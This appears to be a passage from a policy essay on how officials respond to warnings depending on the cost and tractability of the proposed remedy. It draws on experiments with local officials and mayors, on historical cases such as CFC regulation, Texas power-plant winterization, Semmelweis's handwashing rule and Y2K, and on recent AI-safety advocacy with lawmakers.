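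Officials gave a programme's effects the same weight whether or not the politics were favourable. A cost-benefit rule that accounts for the chance of passing predicts that they would give effects more weight when the politics were favourable, because a better remedy is worth more when it is likely to pass. Officials may have departed from this rule because they were only recommending a programme to a manager and would not have had to spend effort or favours getting it through.

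Officials were less careful about whether the evidence was sound. They treated a focus group result as almost as good a reason to act as one from a randomised experiment. They also showed a halo effect, in which one attractive feature improved their opinion of unrelated ones. They rated programmes with large effects as better tested (*d* = 0.33) and more likely to work elsewhere (*d* = 0.17) than programmes with no effect whose descriptions were otherwise equivalent. They judged other features more accurately, for instance rating expensive programmes as more expensive and programmes built on existing processes as more feasible.

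The halo effect further tempts advocates of AI safety measures to overstate how well a remedy would work. If officials judge a study's quality partly by the size of its result, a bold claim may sound better supported than a modest one. The units used to report a result also matter. Programmes with large effects did more than 10 points better when the table gave the result as a percentage change than when it gave percentage points or standard deviations. A fall in evictions from 6% to 4.5%, for example, is a drop of 25%, or of 1.5 percentage points. Similarly, "halves the risk" will probably impress officials more than "reduces the risk from 2% to 1%".

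The sample limits how far these results apply to legislators. The researchers sent the survey to 227,721 local government employees, and 0.7% responded. Some of the others may never have received it, since the researchers had to guess the email addresses. People who answer a university survey about evidence probably care about evidence more than their colleagues do. Only 2.5% of participants, or about 43 people, held elected office, while more than three quarters were frontline staff or lower-level managers. Nearly 72% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Participants in different roles gave similar answers, but the study was too small to detect most differences between roles. Participants also did not risk losing votes over their answers about Cityville.

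Spohn and colleagues also used a language model to check 15,995 policy research documents for the same kinds of information. About 88% described the evaluation method, which had little influence on officials. About 30% gave the programme's cost, and fewer than 12% mentioned its political context, which officials weighted more than anything except the effect. Automated coding on this scale is rough, but the differences are large. Researchers who write about AI risk may well leave out the same things, and officials would then have to guess the cost and politics.

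### From evidence to adopted policy

Officials give up nothing when they choose from a table, so it matters whether they also act on evidence in their own jobs. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues tested this in two experiments that together covered 2,150 Brazilian municipalities (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021). Brazilian mayors decide many local matters themselves, which makes them unusually useful for studying how a leader's beliefs become policy.

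In the smaller experiment, 764 officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores in their own municipality. They had lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and could spend some to see the result of a real study. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Officials who saw a result generally moved their estimates towards it, although about a quarter did not change theirs. The researchers found no sign that officials gave more weight to results that confirmed their existing beliefs. Officials whom the evidence made more optimistic were also willing to pay more for practical advice on running such a programme. This is one of the few experiments to link officials' belief that a remedy works to their interest in carrying it out, though spending lottery tickets is very different from spending a municipal budget.

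The larger experiment measured adoption. In late 2016, 1,818 mayors were due to attend a training convention, and the researchers randomly invited 881 of them to a 45-minute session on collecting taxes. A local instructor explained that letters reminding people to pay had increased tax compliance in randomised trials, by 12% in the main estimate, especially when the letters mentioned the deadline, possible fines and the fact that most people pay on time. Mayors also received a short written summary.

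Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities. Attending the session raised the use of reminder letters by about 10 percentage points, from a base of 32% among municipalities whose mayors had not been invited. Tax officials and mayors gave similar answers, so mayors were probably not just saying what the researchers hoped to hear. Mayors who attended, and their tax officials, also had more accurate beliefs about how well the letters worked.

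The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 21 points. Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so the researchers had to scale up the roughly 4-point difference between invited and uninvited municipalities. Hjort and colleagues also could not rule out that the same recommendation without any evidence would have worked as well, perhaps because the mayors heard a good idea from an organisation they trusted.

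The researchers chose reminder letters because they were cheap, easy and not obviously controversial. The letters also bring in money that mayors want, and a mayor can order them without a vote in a national parliament, so they were favourable on nearly every part of perceived tractability. Even so, on these figures probably more than half of the municipalities whose mayors attended had no reminder letters one to two years later. A licensing law for AI developers is more expensive and more controversial, so evidence in its favour would presumably move fewer legislators to act. The researchers themselves expected beliefs to affect policy less when a measure costs more or is more politically sensitive.

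### Evidence that suits the other side

Reminder letters do not divide the parties, so we can learn little from the Brazilian results about remedies that officials dislike. Two American experiments tested more divisive ones. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2021) gave local and state policymakers expert findings on three policy debates. Some findings suited Republicans better and others Democrats. Policymakers moved towards the evidence whether or not it suited their side. In *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, Hicks, Bondi and colleagues found the study nearly perfectly replicable. This is reassuring about the analysis, but a new group of officials could still respond differently.

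In Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, Daniel Bergan and three colleagues at Michigan State University describe an experiment with 232 elected local officials. The group was smaller than Spohn's but made up entirely of politicians. The officials read strong or weak evidence about two of four policies: stand-your-ground laws on self-defence and focused deterrence of crime, which conservatives tend to favour, and rent control and cash assistance, which liberals tend to favour. Strong evidence came from several studies with large samples, and weak evidence from a single small study or an anecdote. Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it. Ideology sometimes affected how officials rated the evidence, and conservatives were less persuaded by strong research on cash assistance.

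Strong evidence worked much better than weak evidence here, although Spohn's participants had hardly distinguished a randomised experiment from a focus group. The two results are compatible. The Cityville tables varied the quality of the evidence but kept the result the same. Bergan's team used real sources, so the strong and weak messages could also differ in what they reported. The strong message on cash assistance drew on reviews of many American programmes, and the weak one on a local news story about a small programme in Birmingham, Alabama. Officials may therefore have responded to the claim or its breadth as much as to the method behind it.

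Both experiments are evidence against the idea that officials reject whatever conflicts with their politics. But they changed opinions about whether a policy works, not about whether a problem exists. Solution aversion predicts that a Republican official who dislikes rent control will doubt that tenants face a housing problem, and neither experiment is known to have tested that. Spohn and colleagues also cite contrary research by Christensen and Moynihan, which concluded that politicians resist attempts to correct their biases more than the public does.

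### Competing for attention

Researchers emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI, including a story in some emails, expert information in others and neither in the rest. Stories drew about as much engagement as expert information, and both drew more than the emails with neither. The experiment varied the form of the message and did not compare remedies. It measured only attention, so it cannot show whether legislators who clicked on a link found the danger more believable or supported a measure against it.

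Danish researchers tested which information about a problem attracts politicians. Four weeks before the local elections of November 2021, they emailed 6,281 candidates a link to a report on climate change or public schools. Different versions of the email advertised statistics, public opinion, the positions of rival parties or media coverage. About a quarter of the candidates clicked, a high rate for people in the middle of a campaign. Click rates were 26.9% for statistics, 26.5% for public opinion, 24.4% for rival parties and 23.2% for media coverage. The gap between statistics and media coverage was wider among candidates who already held a seat, at 28.9% to 18.9%.

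In interviews afterwards, candidates said they often heard about a problem from citizens and then looked at the numbers to see whether it was real. This check is hard to apply to warnings of AI catastrophe, since there are no statistics on an event that has never happened. Some interviewees also said they would rather ignore populist parties that concentrate on problems that are "difficult or impossible to solve". They were talking about rivals, and they conceded that they had to give such parties some attention because the parties can influence voters. Still, this is a rare example of politicians giving intractability as a reason to leave a problem alone.

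Alarm may not help to get emails read either. Loria, Pugel and colleagues (2025), in *Email outreach attracts the US policymakers' attention to climate change*, ran four trials, each with between 6,642 and 7,620 policymakers, using emails that linked to a climate fact sheet. They tested three common advocacy techniques: telling recipients what others do or think, using numbers, and using emotional language. In all four trials the plain version got more clicks. Emotional language is not the same as a fear appeal, and clicks don't measure beliefs. Still, the emotional email did worse with this audience, the opposite of what the health experiments would lead advocates to expect.

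*Encouraging politicians to act on climate*, by Pereira, Giger and colleagues, reports an experiment in which getting politicians' attention did not lead to commitment. In spring 2021, a research programme at Oxford emailed 21,932 local politicians in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Switzerland, inviting them to a webinar on how towns can cut their net carbon emissions to zero. Of these, 5,298 opened the invitation. The researchers varied whether a climate scientist or a local politician sent it, and whether it stressed benefits in the near term or over the coming decades. In Britain and the United States, some versions also included figures on local support for climate action.

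Across the five European countries, politicians were 2.3 percentage points more likely to click when the scientist had sent the invitation. American politicians were 4.2 points less likely to click, though this difference could be due to chance, and the drop was largest among Republicans. Stressing benefits in the distant future made politicians click on slightly fewer links, mainly in the United States. This result is weak, but it fits the idea that politicians discount rewards that come after the next election.

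Nineteen days after the invitation, a follow-up email asked politicians to join a United Nations campaign in which cities promise to reach net zero. The sender and time horizon of the first email made no difference to how many clicked the link in the follow-up. Even a click was only a modest test of commitment, because the researchers could not see whether a town went on to make a pledge. They had also deliberately kept the intervention light to avoid determining public policy through an experiment, which made large effects unlikely.

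The figures on local opinion did not increase interest on average, but they made American politicians respond more to what their voters wanted. Among those who received the figures, a county with five points more support for regulating carbon emissions had a click rate about 10 points higher, relative to politicians without the figures. By the study's estimates, the figures raised interest where support was above roughly 74% and lowered it below that level. Support ranged from 65% to 85%, so telling politicians that most of their voters agreed did not always help. Similarly, a legislator who learns that 60% of voters want a new AI law may have assumed that support was higher, and may become less interested as a result.

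### The same warning with and without a remedy

When officials already accept that a problem exists, they respond to evidence that a remedy works and, less strongly, to signs that it is feasible. The Cityville instructions gave the eviction rate and the cost of housing evicted families, so participants did not have to be persuaded that evictions were a problem. Brazilian mayors already wanted more tax revenue. A legislator who hears that an AI system could escape human control has to judge the danger and the remedy at once, usually without data on either, and the experiments do not show how one judgement affects the other.

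No published experiment seems to have given officials the same warning with and without a remedy. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* tested different emails to US state legislators about child maltreatment. Some legislators received national figures on how common it was, others received figures for their own state, and others also received estimates of what it cost the state's public services. The effects on legislators' engagement differed between the parties. The emails varied only in how they described the problem, so the experiment did not test whether offering a solution made a difference.

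Spohn's team asked participants to rate the programmes' effectiveness, cost, credibility and feasibility, but not how serious evictions were. Adding that rating could have tested part of the question. If officials rated evictions as less serious after reading about expensive or unpopular programmes, that would be solution aversion. If only ineffective programmes had this effect, it would look more like the denial that the EPPM predicts.

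A similar experiment on AI would be hard to run by email. It would send state legislators a warning alone, the same warning with a reporting rule, or the same warning with a licensing system. If 7,300 offices were split into three groups and a quarter of the offices clicked, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 3.5 percentage points. The largest difference between the Danish emails was 3.7 points. Researchers would therefore need to email nearly every state legislator in the country to detect an effect of realistic size, and far fewer would answer a survey about how likely the danger seemed.

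National legislatures are too small for experiments to detect small differences in click rates. If researchers split the 535 voting members of the US Congress into two groups, the groups' click rates would have to differ by about 11 percentage points to be reliably distinguished from chance. National politicians, including party leaders and ministers, have taken part in experiments in Belgium, Canada and Israel, but they only estimated how likely they were to read on after seeing short summaries that framed an issue in different ways. For decisions as large as a ban or a licensing law, the available evidence comes from warnings that governments have actually received, whose remedies were not randomly assigned.

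## Past warnings and the cost of the available fix

Governments have often had to decide whether to pay for the remedy proposed in a warning. Ozone is the most useful case, because scientists issued one warning about chemicals that were easy to replace in some products and hard to replace in others. The other cases are a 1983 report on global warming, advice to protect Texas power plants from cold, a Viennese doctor's handwashing rule and the Year 2000 computer fault. The five cases differ in what the remedy cost and who would have had to pay.

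### Spray cans and refrigerators

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that scientists had suggested in 1971 that each 1% loss of ozone would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year. CFCs were cheap, stable and non-toxic. About half of the world's supply went into spray cans as a propellant, and most of the rest into refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and solvents.

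Replacing CFCs in spray cans was easy, because manufacturers could switch to another gas or a hand pump. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, treats these changes as essentially free. American consumers more than halved their demand for aerosols, and some large manufacturers dropped CFCs before the government required it. CFC emissions from aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's press release *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978).

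In March 1978 three federal agencies banned "non-essential" CFC sprays. Chemical companies had to stop making CFCs for most sprays by 15 October, and spray makers had two months longer. Some inhalers, insecticides and aircraft maintenance products were exempt. The agencies left refrigerators and air conditioners for a later decision, which the EPA expected to make in 1979.

In October 1980, the EPA proposed freezing total CFC production at then-current levels and letting companies trade permits. The danger by then looked worse than before, according to *EPA Regulation of Chlorofluorocarbons* (Rabin, 1981), written by a law professor who had just spent a year at the agency. The National Academy of Sciences estimated that emissions at 1977 levels would eventually destroy 16.5% of the ozone layer.

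But the remedy looked much less attractive than the aerosol ban had. The think tank Rand had found no way to replace CFCs in car air conditioners or building insulation with the technology of the time. The United States produced only about a third of world emissions, and the EPA calculated that a 70% American cut would reduce the eventual ozone loss only from 32% to 26% if no other country acted.

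Palmer and Quinn (1981), in *Economic Impact Assessment of a Chlorofluorocarbon Production Cap*, estimated that a cap would cost the whole economy between $275 million and $342 million over the decade. It would also transfer up to twelve times as much, around $4 billion at the upper estimate, from industries that used CFCs and their customers to other parts of the economy. The cap was therefore cheap for the country but expensive for the companies most likely to lobby against it. Those companies did lobby against the proposal, and it went no further.

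The contrast between 1978 and 1980 supports the idea that a cheaper remedy is more likely to be adopted, since the same agency was acting on the same theory of harm. But other changes may also explain the outcome. Ronald Reagan, who opposed new regulation, became president in January 1981. The warning also weakened when new academy reports in 1982 and 1983 cut the expected ozone loss to 2–4% (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*).

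Some cheap measures also went unused. *Technical Options for Reducing Chlorofluorocarbon Emissions* (Mooz, Dole and colleagues, 1982) examined about 100 ways of reducing emissions from products other than aerosols. Nine of them together could have cut those emissions by about a third without serious harm to the national economy. The United States adopted no such programme at the time, so the cost of a complete phase-out can't fully explain the inaction.

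A cheap remedy was not enough in Europe either. Spray makers there could have used the same pumps and gases, but the European Community rejected an American-style ban and settled for a freeze on production capacity and a partial cut in aerosol use. Britain earned foreign exchange by exporting CFCs, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest producers. A ban would have cost the company a good deal, even though the American ban cost shoppers almost nothing.

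### Whether substitutes made the treaty possible

In September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol. EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993) records that they agreed to cut production and imports of certain CFCs to half of 1986 levels by 1998. The cuts covered the refrigerants and solvents that the United States had left alone in 1980. A common explanation for the change is that industry had since found affordable substitutes.

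Maxwell and Briscoe argue that by 1986 the American company DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had commercial reasons to want regulation. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too much capacity, and CFCs were no longer very profitable. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of CFCs, with fewer competitors. Refrigerator makers could absorb the higher price because coolant was a small part of a refrigerator's cost. But nobody would buy the substitutes while the cheaper CFCs were legal, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. It publicly supported international limits in September 1986.

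Edward Parson, who wrote a history of ozone protection, rejects the idea that substitutes were ready in his reply in Grist, *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011). He cites a 1979 DuPont report that described alternatives as possible in principle but at least twice as expensive and ten years of research away. DuPont and its competitors stopped that research within about a year, once the threat of regulation had receded. They accepted the idea of a freeze in 1986 but protested against the 50% cut throughout the negotiations. On Parson's account, the breakthroughs that made substitutes workable began in early 1988, and the companies pursued them because of the treaty.

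The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. thought this was overstated. In a reply reproduced in In It for the Gold's *Lost in Ozone Again* (2011), he pointed out that DuPont had identified HFC-134a, the leading substitute for use in refrigerators, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. He also relayed an email from a lawyer who had represented a car-parts trade association in 1987. The lawyer recalled that the industry already knew substitutes existed, expected them to cost more and work slightly less well, and had estimated the cost to consumers.

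Dugoua tested the two accounts by counting patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 possible CFC substitutes. Few appeared before 1987, and the number was not rising. After the treaty, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400% relative to other industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone, or by about 135% under a different statistical method. If companies had been hiding a finished invention, they should have rushed to patent it as soon as governments signed. Instead the number climbed gradually, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989.

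This supports Parson on when most of the work happened. It doesn't contradict Pielke, because a patented way to make a chemical doesn't show that a refrigerator can run safely on it for fifteen years. Policymakers in 1987 needed only to believe that industry could develop substitutes in time and at a tolerable price, and that belief had changed more than the technology had. At an EPA workshop in mid-1986, DuPont repeated what it had said in 1979, having done no further research. Most people had taken this in 1979 to mean that substitutes were a remote prospect, but in 1986, with some encouragement from environmentalists and EPA officials, they took it to mean that a few more years of work and a higher price would probably produce some. Parson thinks this change in interpretation helped the negotiations only a little.

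The ozone hole probably did more to restart the negotiations. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957, far more than anyone had predicted. Maxwell and Briscoe credit the alarming image of a "hole" with breaking the political deadlock, even though scientists did not firmly attribute it to CFCs until March 1988, after the treaty. Substitutes were no further along in 1985 than in 1981, so the discovery explains the timing better.

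The hole does not explain why governments agreed on such a deep cut. Reagan's officials were still divided in 1987, and Sunstein credits a cost-benefit study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers with helping to settle the argument. A similar estimate by the EPA put the treaty's benefits to the United States at $3,575 billion, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths through 2165, and its costs at $21 billion. By the cost-benefit rule, joining would have been worthwhile even with only a 0.6% chance that those benefits were real. If the United States had cut CFCs without any other country, the benefits would have been $1,373 billion for the same cost. Sunstein notes that the EPA may have had an interest in making the treaty look good, but no systematic analysis at the time contradicted it. Reagan had twice had skin cancer removed, which may also have mattered.

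After the 1987 treaty, governments set up a panel of industry experts to find out how far each use of CFCs could be reduced. In *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Parson contrasts the panel's work with two 1979 studies, which had concluded that the United States could cut CFC use by at most 25% or 50% at any price. The panel repeatedly found that faster and deeper cuts were possible, and was usually right. Parson thinks this was because companies facing a 50% cut needed help and so shared what they knew. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out several CFCs completely, a stronger remedy that the modest but binding first one had made tractable.

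This gives some hope to people who propose modest AI rules as a first step, but it depends on features that ozone had and AI may lack. A few companies made CFCs, and an engineer could test whether a new coolant worked. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that ozone depletion was better suited to a technological solution than many other environmental problems, which gave the companies that controlled the technology a central role. No agreed test exists for whether an advanced AI system will stay under human control, so a rule requiring one could lead to a lot of research but no working remedy.

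### A greenhouse warning with a weak remedy

In October 1983 the EPA published *Can we delay a greenhouse warming*. According to its abstract, temperatures could rise by 2°C by the mid-21st century and by 5°C by 2100. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* called the report the government's first warning of serious consequences from a warming atmosphere.

Unlike many people who warn of disaster, the EPA's staff also evaluated remedies. They estimated how far specific policies for limiting fossil fuels would delay the warming over the next 120 years, and assessed whether each was economically and politically feasible. Most readers concluded that even drastic measures would delay it only a little. The abstract of *Can we delay a greenhouse warming* (1983), an Oak Ridge National Laboratory conference paper, reports that the widely held interpretation of the answer was "not much". Limiting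 coal and oil would have raised costs for almost everyone who used electricity or drove a car.

Reagan's officials attacked the warning as "unnecessarily alarmist", according to a Gizmodo interview with Stephen Seidel, the report's main author. No limits on emissions followed. Both the EPPM and solution aversion predict this pattern, since the officials were shown a severe threat and an expensive remedy that hardly worked, and they disputed the threat. However, the same administration was letting the CFC proposal lapse, so it may have treated any environmental warning this way. The harm was also decades off, and the scientific consensus was weaker than it later became.

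The Oak Ridge author disputed the "not much" reading, noting that the EPA's scenarios included other gases, such as methane and nitrous oxide, whose role scientists poorly understood. If those gases caused a large share of the projected warming, restricting fossil fuels alone would look weak. The remedy may therefore have seemed less effective than a broader one would have been. The National Academy of Sciences had already noted that CFCs trap heat too. Four years later governments agreed to cut CFCs, but because of a different warning, about skin cancer, with a cheaper remedy.

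Later climate negotiations fit the cost explanation better than the 1983 report does. The United States signed a climate convention in 1992 after resisting any numerical limits on emissions. It then refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which did set limits. Sunstein attributes the refusal to influential analyses that put the American costs of Kyoto far above the American benefits, the reverse of the estimates for the Montreal Protocol. European governments had resisted CFC controls and then supported Kyoto, so whether a country tends to listen to scientists explains little. Sunstein claims only that officials of both parties believed the treaty was a bad deal, not that the estimates were correct.

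### Winter in Texas

Winterizing a power plant means protecting it from cold, for example by insulating pipes and heating instruments that would otherwise freeze. In the first week of February 2011, several days of frost shut down power plants across Texas and its neighbours. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, reports in *February 2011 Southwest Cold Weather Event* (2011) that 1.3 million customers had no electricity at the worst point and 4.4 million lost it at some time.

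NERC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) investigated, and in August 2011 they recommended winterization. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2011) quoted their view that the measures were "reasonable economically". It was also an old recommendation. The investigators' report, FERC (2011), covered earlier cold spells, and they found that many generating companies had failed to act on lessons from previous freezes. BNN Bloomberg (2021) noted that some of the same equipment had failed in December 1989.

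However, they recommended only that states in the region consider whether to require winterization plans, according to Knowledge Problem's *FERC, NERC conclude weather related causes explain most electric power*. In response, according to The Flaw's *The Blind Eye Blizzard*, Texas's utility commission proposed rules that would require more detailed emergency plans and better assessments of how power plants would cope with extreme weather. ERCOT, which runs the Texas grid, objected to collecting some of the information. Winterizing the plants stayed largely voluntary.

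In February 2021 a stronger storm caused the largest controlled power cut in US history. In Texas alone the blackouts reached over 4.5 million people and lasted up to four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures* (2021). S&P Global (2021) reported an estimated cost to the Texan economy of $80 billion to $130 billion. FERC's chair, Richard Glick, said in Community Impact's *Federal report finds more work is need to prevent power outages* (2021) that the 2011 recommendations "were not acted on". In August 2021 FERC approved a standard that requires generating companies to have cold-weather plans that include protection against freezing. NERC was already working on this standard when the storm arrived, so the disaster alone didn't produce it.

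The best explanation for the ten-year delay is that plant owners had to pay for winterization, while families and businesses bore most of the harm when the power failed. Owners did have some incentive to winterize, because wholesale prices rose to $3,000 per megawatt-hour during the 2011 freeze and a plant that kept running could make a lot of money. But they had to weigh a certain expense against a severe freeze that might not come for another twenty years. An AI developer that pays for safety tests is in a similar position, since most of the benefit goes to everyone else.

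It is less clear that the advice would have prevented the 2021 blackouts. Much of the gas supply had also failed in 2011, and a gas-fired plant cannot run without gas, however well insulated it is. The 2021 storm was much more severe, so plants prepared for the 2011 storm might still have frozen. Texas regulators may therefore have had reason to doubt that the remedy would work, although their known objections were about collecting information.

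### Cheap and resisted, costly and repaired

The cheapest remedy in this section did not meet the least resistance, so money was not all that mattered. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis worked in the maternity department of Vienna's General Hospital, where many more women died of childbed fever in the clinic for doctors and medical students than in the one for midwives. *Ignaz Semmelweis* explains that he found the cause in 1847, when a colleague whom a student had cut during an autopsy died with symptoms like those of the dying mothers. Doctors were going straight from corpses to women in labour. Semmelweis had them wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths fell sharply.

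The solution cost very little, but the doctors had to accept that they had been infecting their own patients. *Pioneering Hand Hygiene* describes how this alienated many of them. Their reaction resembles solution aversion, though the diagnosis offended them and the remedy was only a minor nuisance. They also had intellectual objections. *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)* recounts that Charles Meigs, a highly influential obstetrician, asked how a contagion could be deadly to a woman who had just given birth and harmless to everyone else. Others blamed bowel infections or bad air, and many doubted that one simple measure could solve the problem. They had no germ theory to explain why washing would work.

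Semmelweis was also a poor advocate. He refused for years to publish his findings, and friends who spread them by word of mouth left out his later discovery that living patients could also carry the infection. Critics could then dismiss the theory because it failed to explain some cases. When his book appeared in 1861, readers found the style hard to follow.

The usual story also exaggerates how completely doctors rejected the remedy. *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* argues that most European clinicians rejected Semmelweis's theory but that many of them adopted the chlorine wash anyway. British doctors were already using it because they had accepted early on that the fever was contagious. Doctors who adopt a measure without believing the theory behind it may not keep it up. After Semmelweis left Vienna, his successors officially kept the rule,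 but the clinic's death rate rose again and reached 9.1% in 1854. Semmelweis suspected that the new heads of the clinic had led students to ignore the rule.

The Year 2000 computer fault is the opposite case. Many older programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900, with unpredictable effects on banks, power companies and government offices. Fixing this meant finding and correcting the dates in each system, which was slow and expensive. In 1999, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem warned in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* that no quick fix was in sight, and listed companies whose costs kept rising. AT&T's estimate had gone from $300 million to $900 million, and General Motors' from at most $500 million to $890 million.

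Companies and governments paid for the fix anyway. Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste* puts American spending at about $100 billion, including around $9 billion by the federal government, and worldwide spending at $300 billion to $500 billion. The committee's final report, published on 29 February 2000, was titled *Y2K Aftermath – Crisis Averted*.

This remedy was expensive but otherwise unusually tractable. Programmers knew how to correct a date and could test whether the correction worked. A company that repaired its computers protected its own business without waiting for competitors or Congress. The deadline was also fixed, so nobody could present delay as prudent. Almost none of this is true of advanced AI. Nobody knows when any catastrophe would happen, and one developer's precautions protect against only part of the danger.

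The rival explanation is that people overreacted to Y2K. Stephen Horn, who chaired a House subcommittee on the problem, argued that the federal money was well spent because private companies had made similar choices, and their boards would never have let them waste hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Computerworld's *US Congress backs federal efforts on Y2K*. That isn't very convincing, since boards can copy one another and may pay for repairs partly to avoid lawsuits. Slate points out that the Senate committee avoided looking deeply into whether the money was well spent. But this matters little to the question of uptake, because even if the warning was exaggerated, people believed it and acted on an expensive remedy.

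### Advice in warnings of war

Warnings of war or genocide seem a good test of whether practical advice helps, because governments receive many of them and often do nothing. In *Warning about War*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2020) question the usual explanation, that leaders lack the will to act, and ask what makes a warning persuasive, including who gives it and how the recipient regards that person. They compare warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014, covering three governments and three international organisations.

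King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded* describes the possibility that researchers, in hindsight, have exaggerated the quality of the warnings and underestimated how hard it is for officials to know whom to believe. A foreign minister who receives ten alarming reports in a week can't act on them all, and a practical proposal doesn't help if the minister distrusts the person making it.

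Four conflicts are too few to isolate the effect of actionable advice, especially since the possible remedies differed enormously. Reinforcing peacekeepers in Rwanda was a much smaller undertaking than confronting Russia over Ukraine. An official's trust in the messenger probably also affects how tractable a remedy seems, since few officials can check for themselves whether it would work.

The research is more useful as a check on the other cases. Semmelweis communicated badly, and other Reagan administration officials disowned the EPA's 1983 warning, so in both cases the messenger and the message may have mattered as much as the remedy.

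### Comparing the cases

| Case | Warning | Remedy on offer | Who would pay | What was done | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs in US spray cans, 1978 | Ozone loss, skin cancer | Other gases or pumps, nearly free | Spray makers, a little; CFC producers, in lost sales | Ban on most uses | Consumers were already switching |
| Other US uses of CFCs, 1980 | The same, with higher estimates | Production freeze with tradable permits | Industries using CFCs and their customers | Nothing binding | New president; estimates of the harm soon fell |
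| CFCs worldwide, 1987 | The same, plus the ozone hole | 50% cut, with substitutes expected | CFC users; some producers expected to profit | Treaty, later tightened | The ozone hole raised the alarm |
| Global warming, 1983 | 2°C by mid-century, 5°C by 2100 | Limits on fossil fuels, apparently of little use | Nearly everyone | No limits | Administration opposed to regulation; distant harm |
| Texas power plants, 2011 | More blackouts in severe cold | Winterization, affordable | Plant owners | Mostly voluntary until 2021 | Severe freezes seemed rare |
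| Handwashing, from 1847 | Doctors spread childbed fever | Chlorine wash, very cheap | Doctors, in pride | Uneven adoption | Poor communication; no theory of germs |
| Year 2000 fault, 1990s | Computer failures on a known date | Repairs, very expensive | Owners of the computers | Repairs worldwide | Overreaction |

The cost of the remedy alone explains these outcomes poorly, since the most expensive remedy was adopted and the cheapest was resisted. Whether those who would pay expected to gain explains them better. Computer owners in the 1990s and DuPont in 1986 expected to gain, while Texan plant owners and the users of CFCs in 1980 mostly did not. But this explanation was proposed after the outcomes were known, and with seven cases it would be easy to find another that fits as well.

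People also remember such cases selectively. They call a warning "ignored" when nobody acted and the disaster came. They tend to forget warnings that officials acted on, because no disaster followed, and warnings that turned out to be wrong.

The ignored warnings that people remember cannot show on their own whether cost affected officials' decisions. Suppose officials receive 100 warnings with a cheap remedy and 100 with an expensive one. They act on 80 of the first group and 20 of the second, and a disaster follows one in five of the warnings they ignore. If people remember only the ignored warnings that were followed by disasters, they will remember 4 with a cheap remedy and 16 with an expensive one. Cost affected officials' decisions in this example. But people would remember the same numbers if officials had acted on half of all warnings regardless of cost, and 40 of the 200 had come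 with a cheap remedy and 160 with an expensive one.

Hindsight also changes how tractable a remedy looks. After a loss of at least $80 billion, almost any spending on insulation in Texas seems like a bargain. In 2011, a plant owner had to weigh the same spending against a storm that might never come. Semmelweis is famous because he was right, and few people remember his rivals' theories or remedies.

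A fairer test would start with a complete list of warnings, drawn up before anyone knew how they turned out. Accident investigators could be a source, because they publish recommendations after every major inquiry, whether or not anyone follows them. Researchers could record what each recommendation would cost and who would pay, then check several years later which ones had been carried out.

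## How lawmakers have responded to AI warnings since 2023

Nobody has drawn up a complete list of AI warnings either, but their history is less open to distortion by hindsight because it is too early to tell whether they were right. The evidence comes from advocates' accounts of their meetings with lawmakers, and from the bills, letters and proposals that have followed since 2023.

### What lawmakers asked advocates

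The congressional staffers whom Orpheus met in 2023 often asked to see draft legislation. Orpheus was helping the Center for AI Safety respond to a federal agency's questions about AI accountability. The response, which described a licensing regime, ran to more than 20 pages, but staffers wanted something short that looked like a bill. In hindsight, Orpheus would have brought a draft bill, because staffers seemed to take people who had one more seriously.

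Licensing is one of the heavier burdens a government can place on a developer, so these staffers seem to have cared more at this stage about whether the remedy had been drafted than about how burdensome it was. That fits Kingdon's account, in which a problem needs a worked-out proposal before anyone can act on it. But asking for a draft takes a staffer almost no effort, and it may just be how a busy office separates serious visitors from casual ones. A draft wouldn't have been enough to pass a law. Orpheus came away thinking that it is very hard to get Congress to do anything, since a bill can die at many stages. In 2023 a bill also needed support from both parties, because Democrats held the Senate and Republicans held the House.

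ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), began briefing UK lawmakers in late 2024. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports 140 introductory briefings up to February 2026, 126 with members of the UK Parliament or the devolved legislatures and 14 with only their staff. Halfway through one briefing, a parliamentarian asked what to do about the problem and added, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do."

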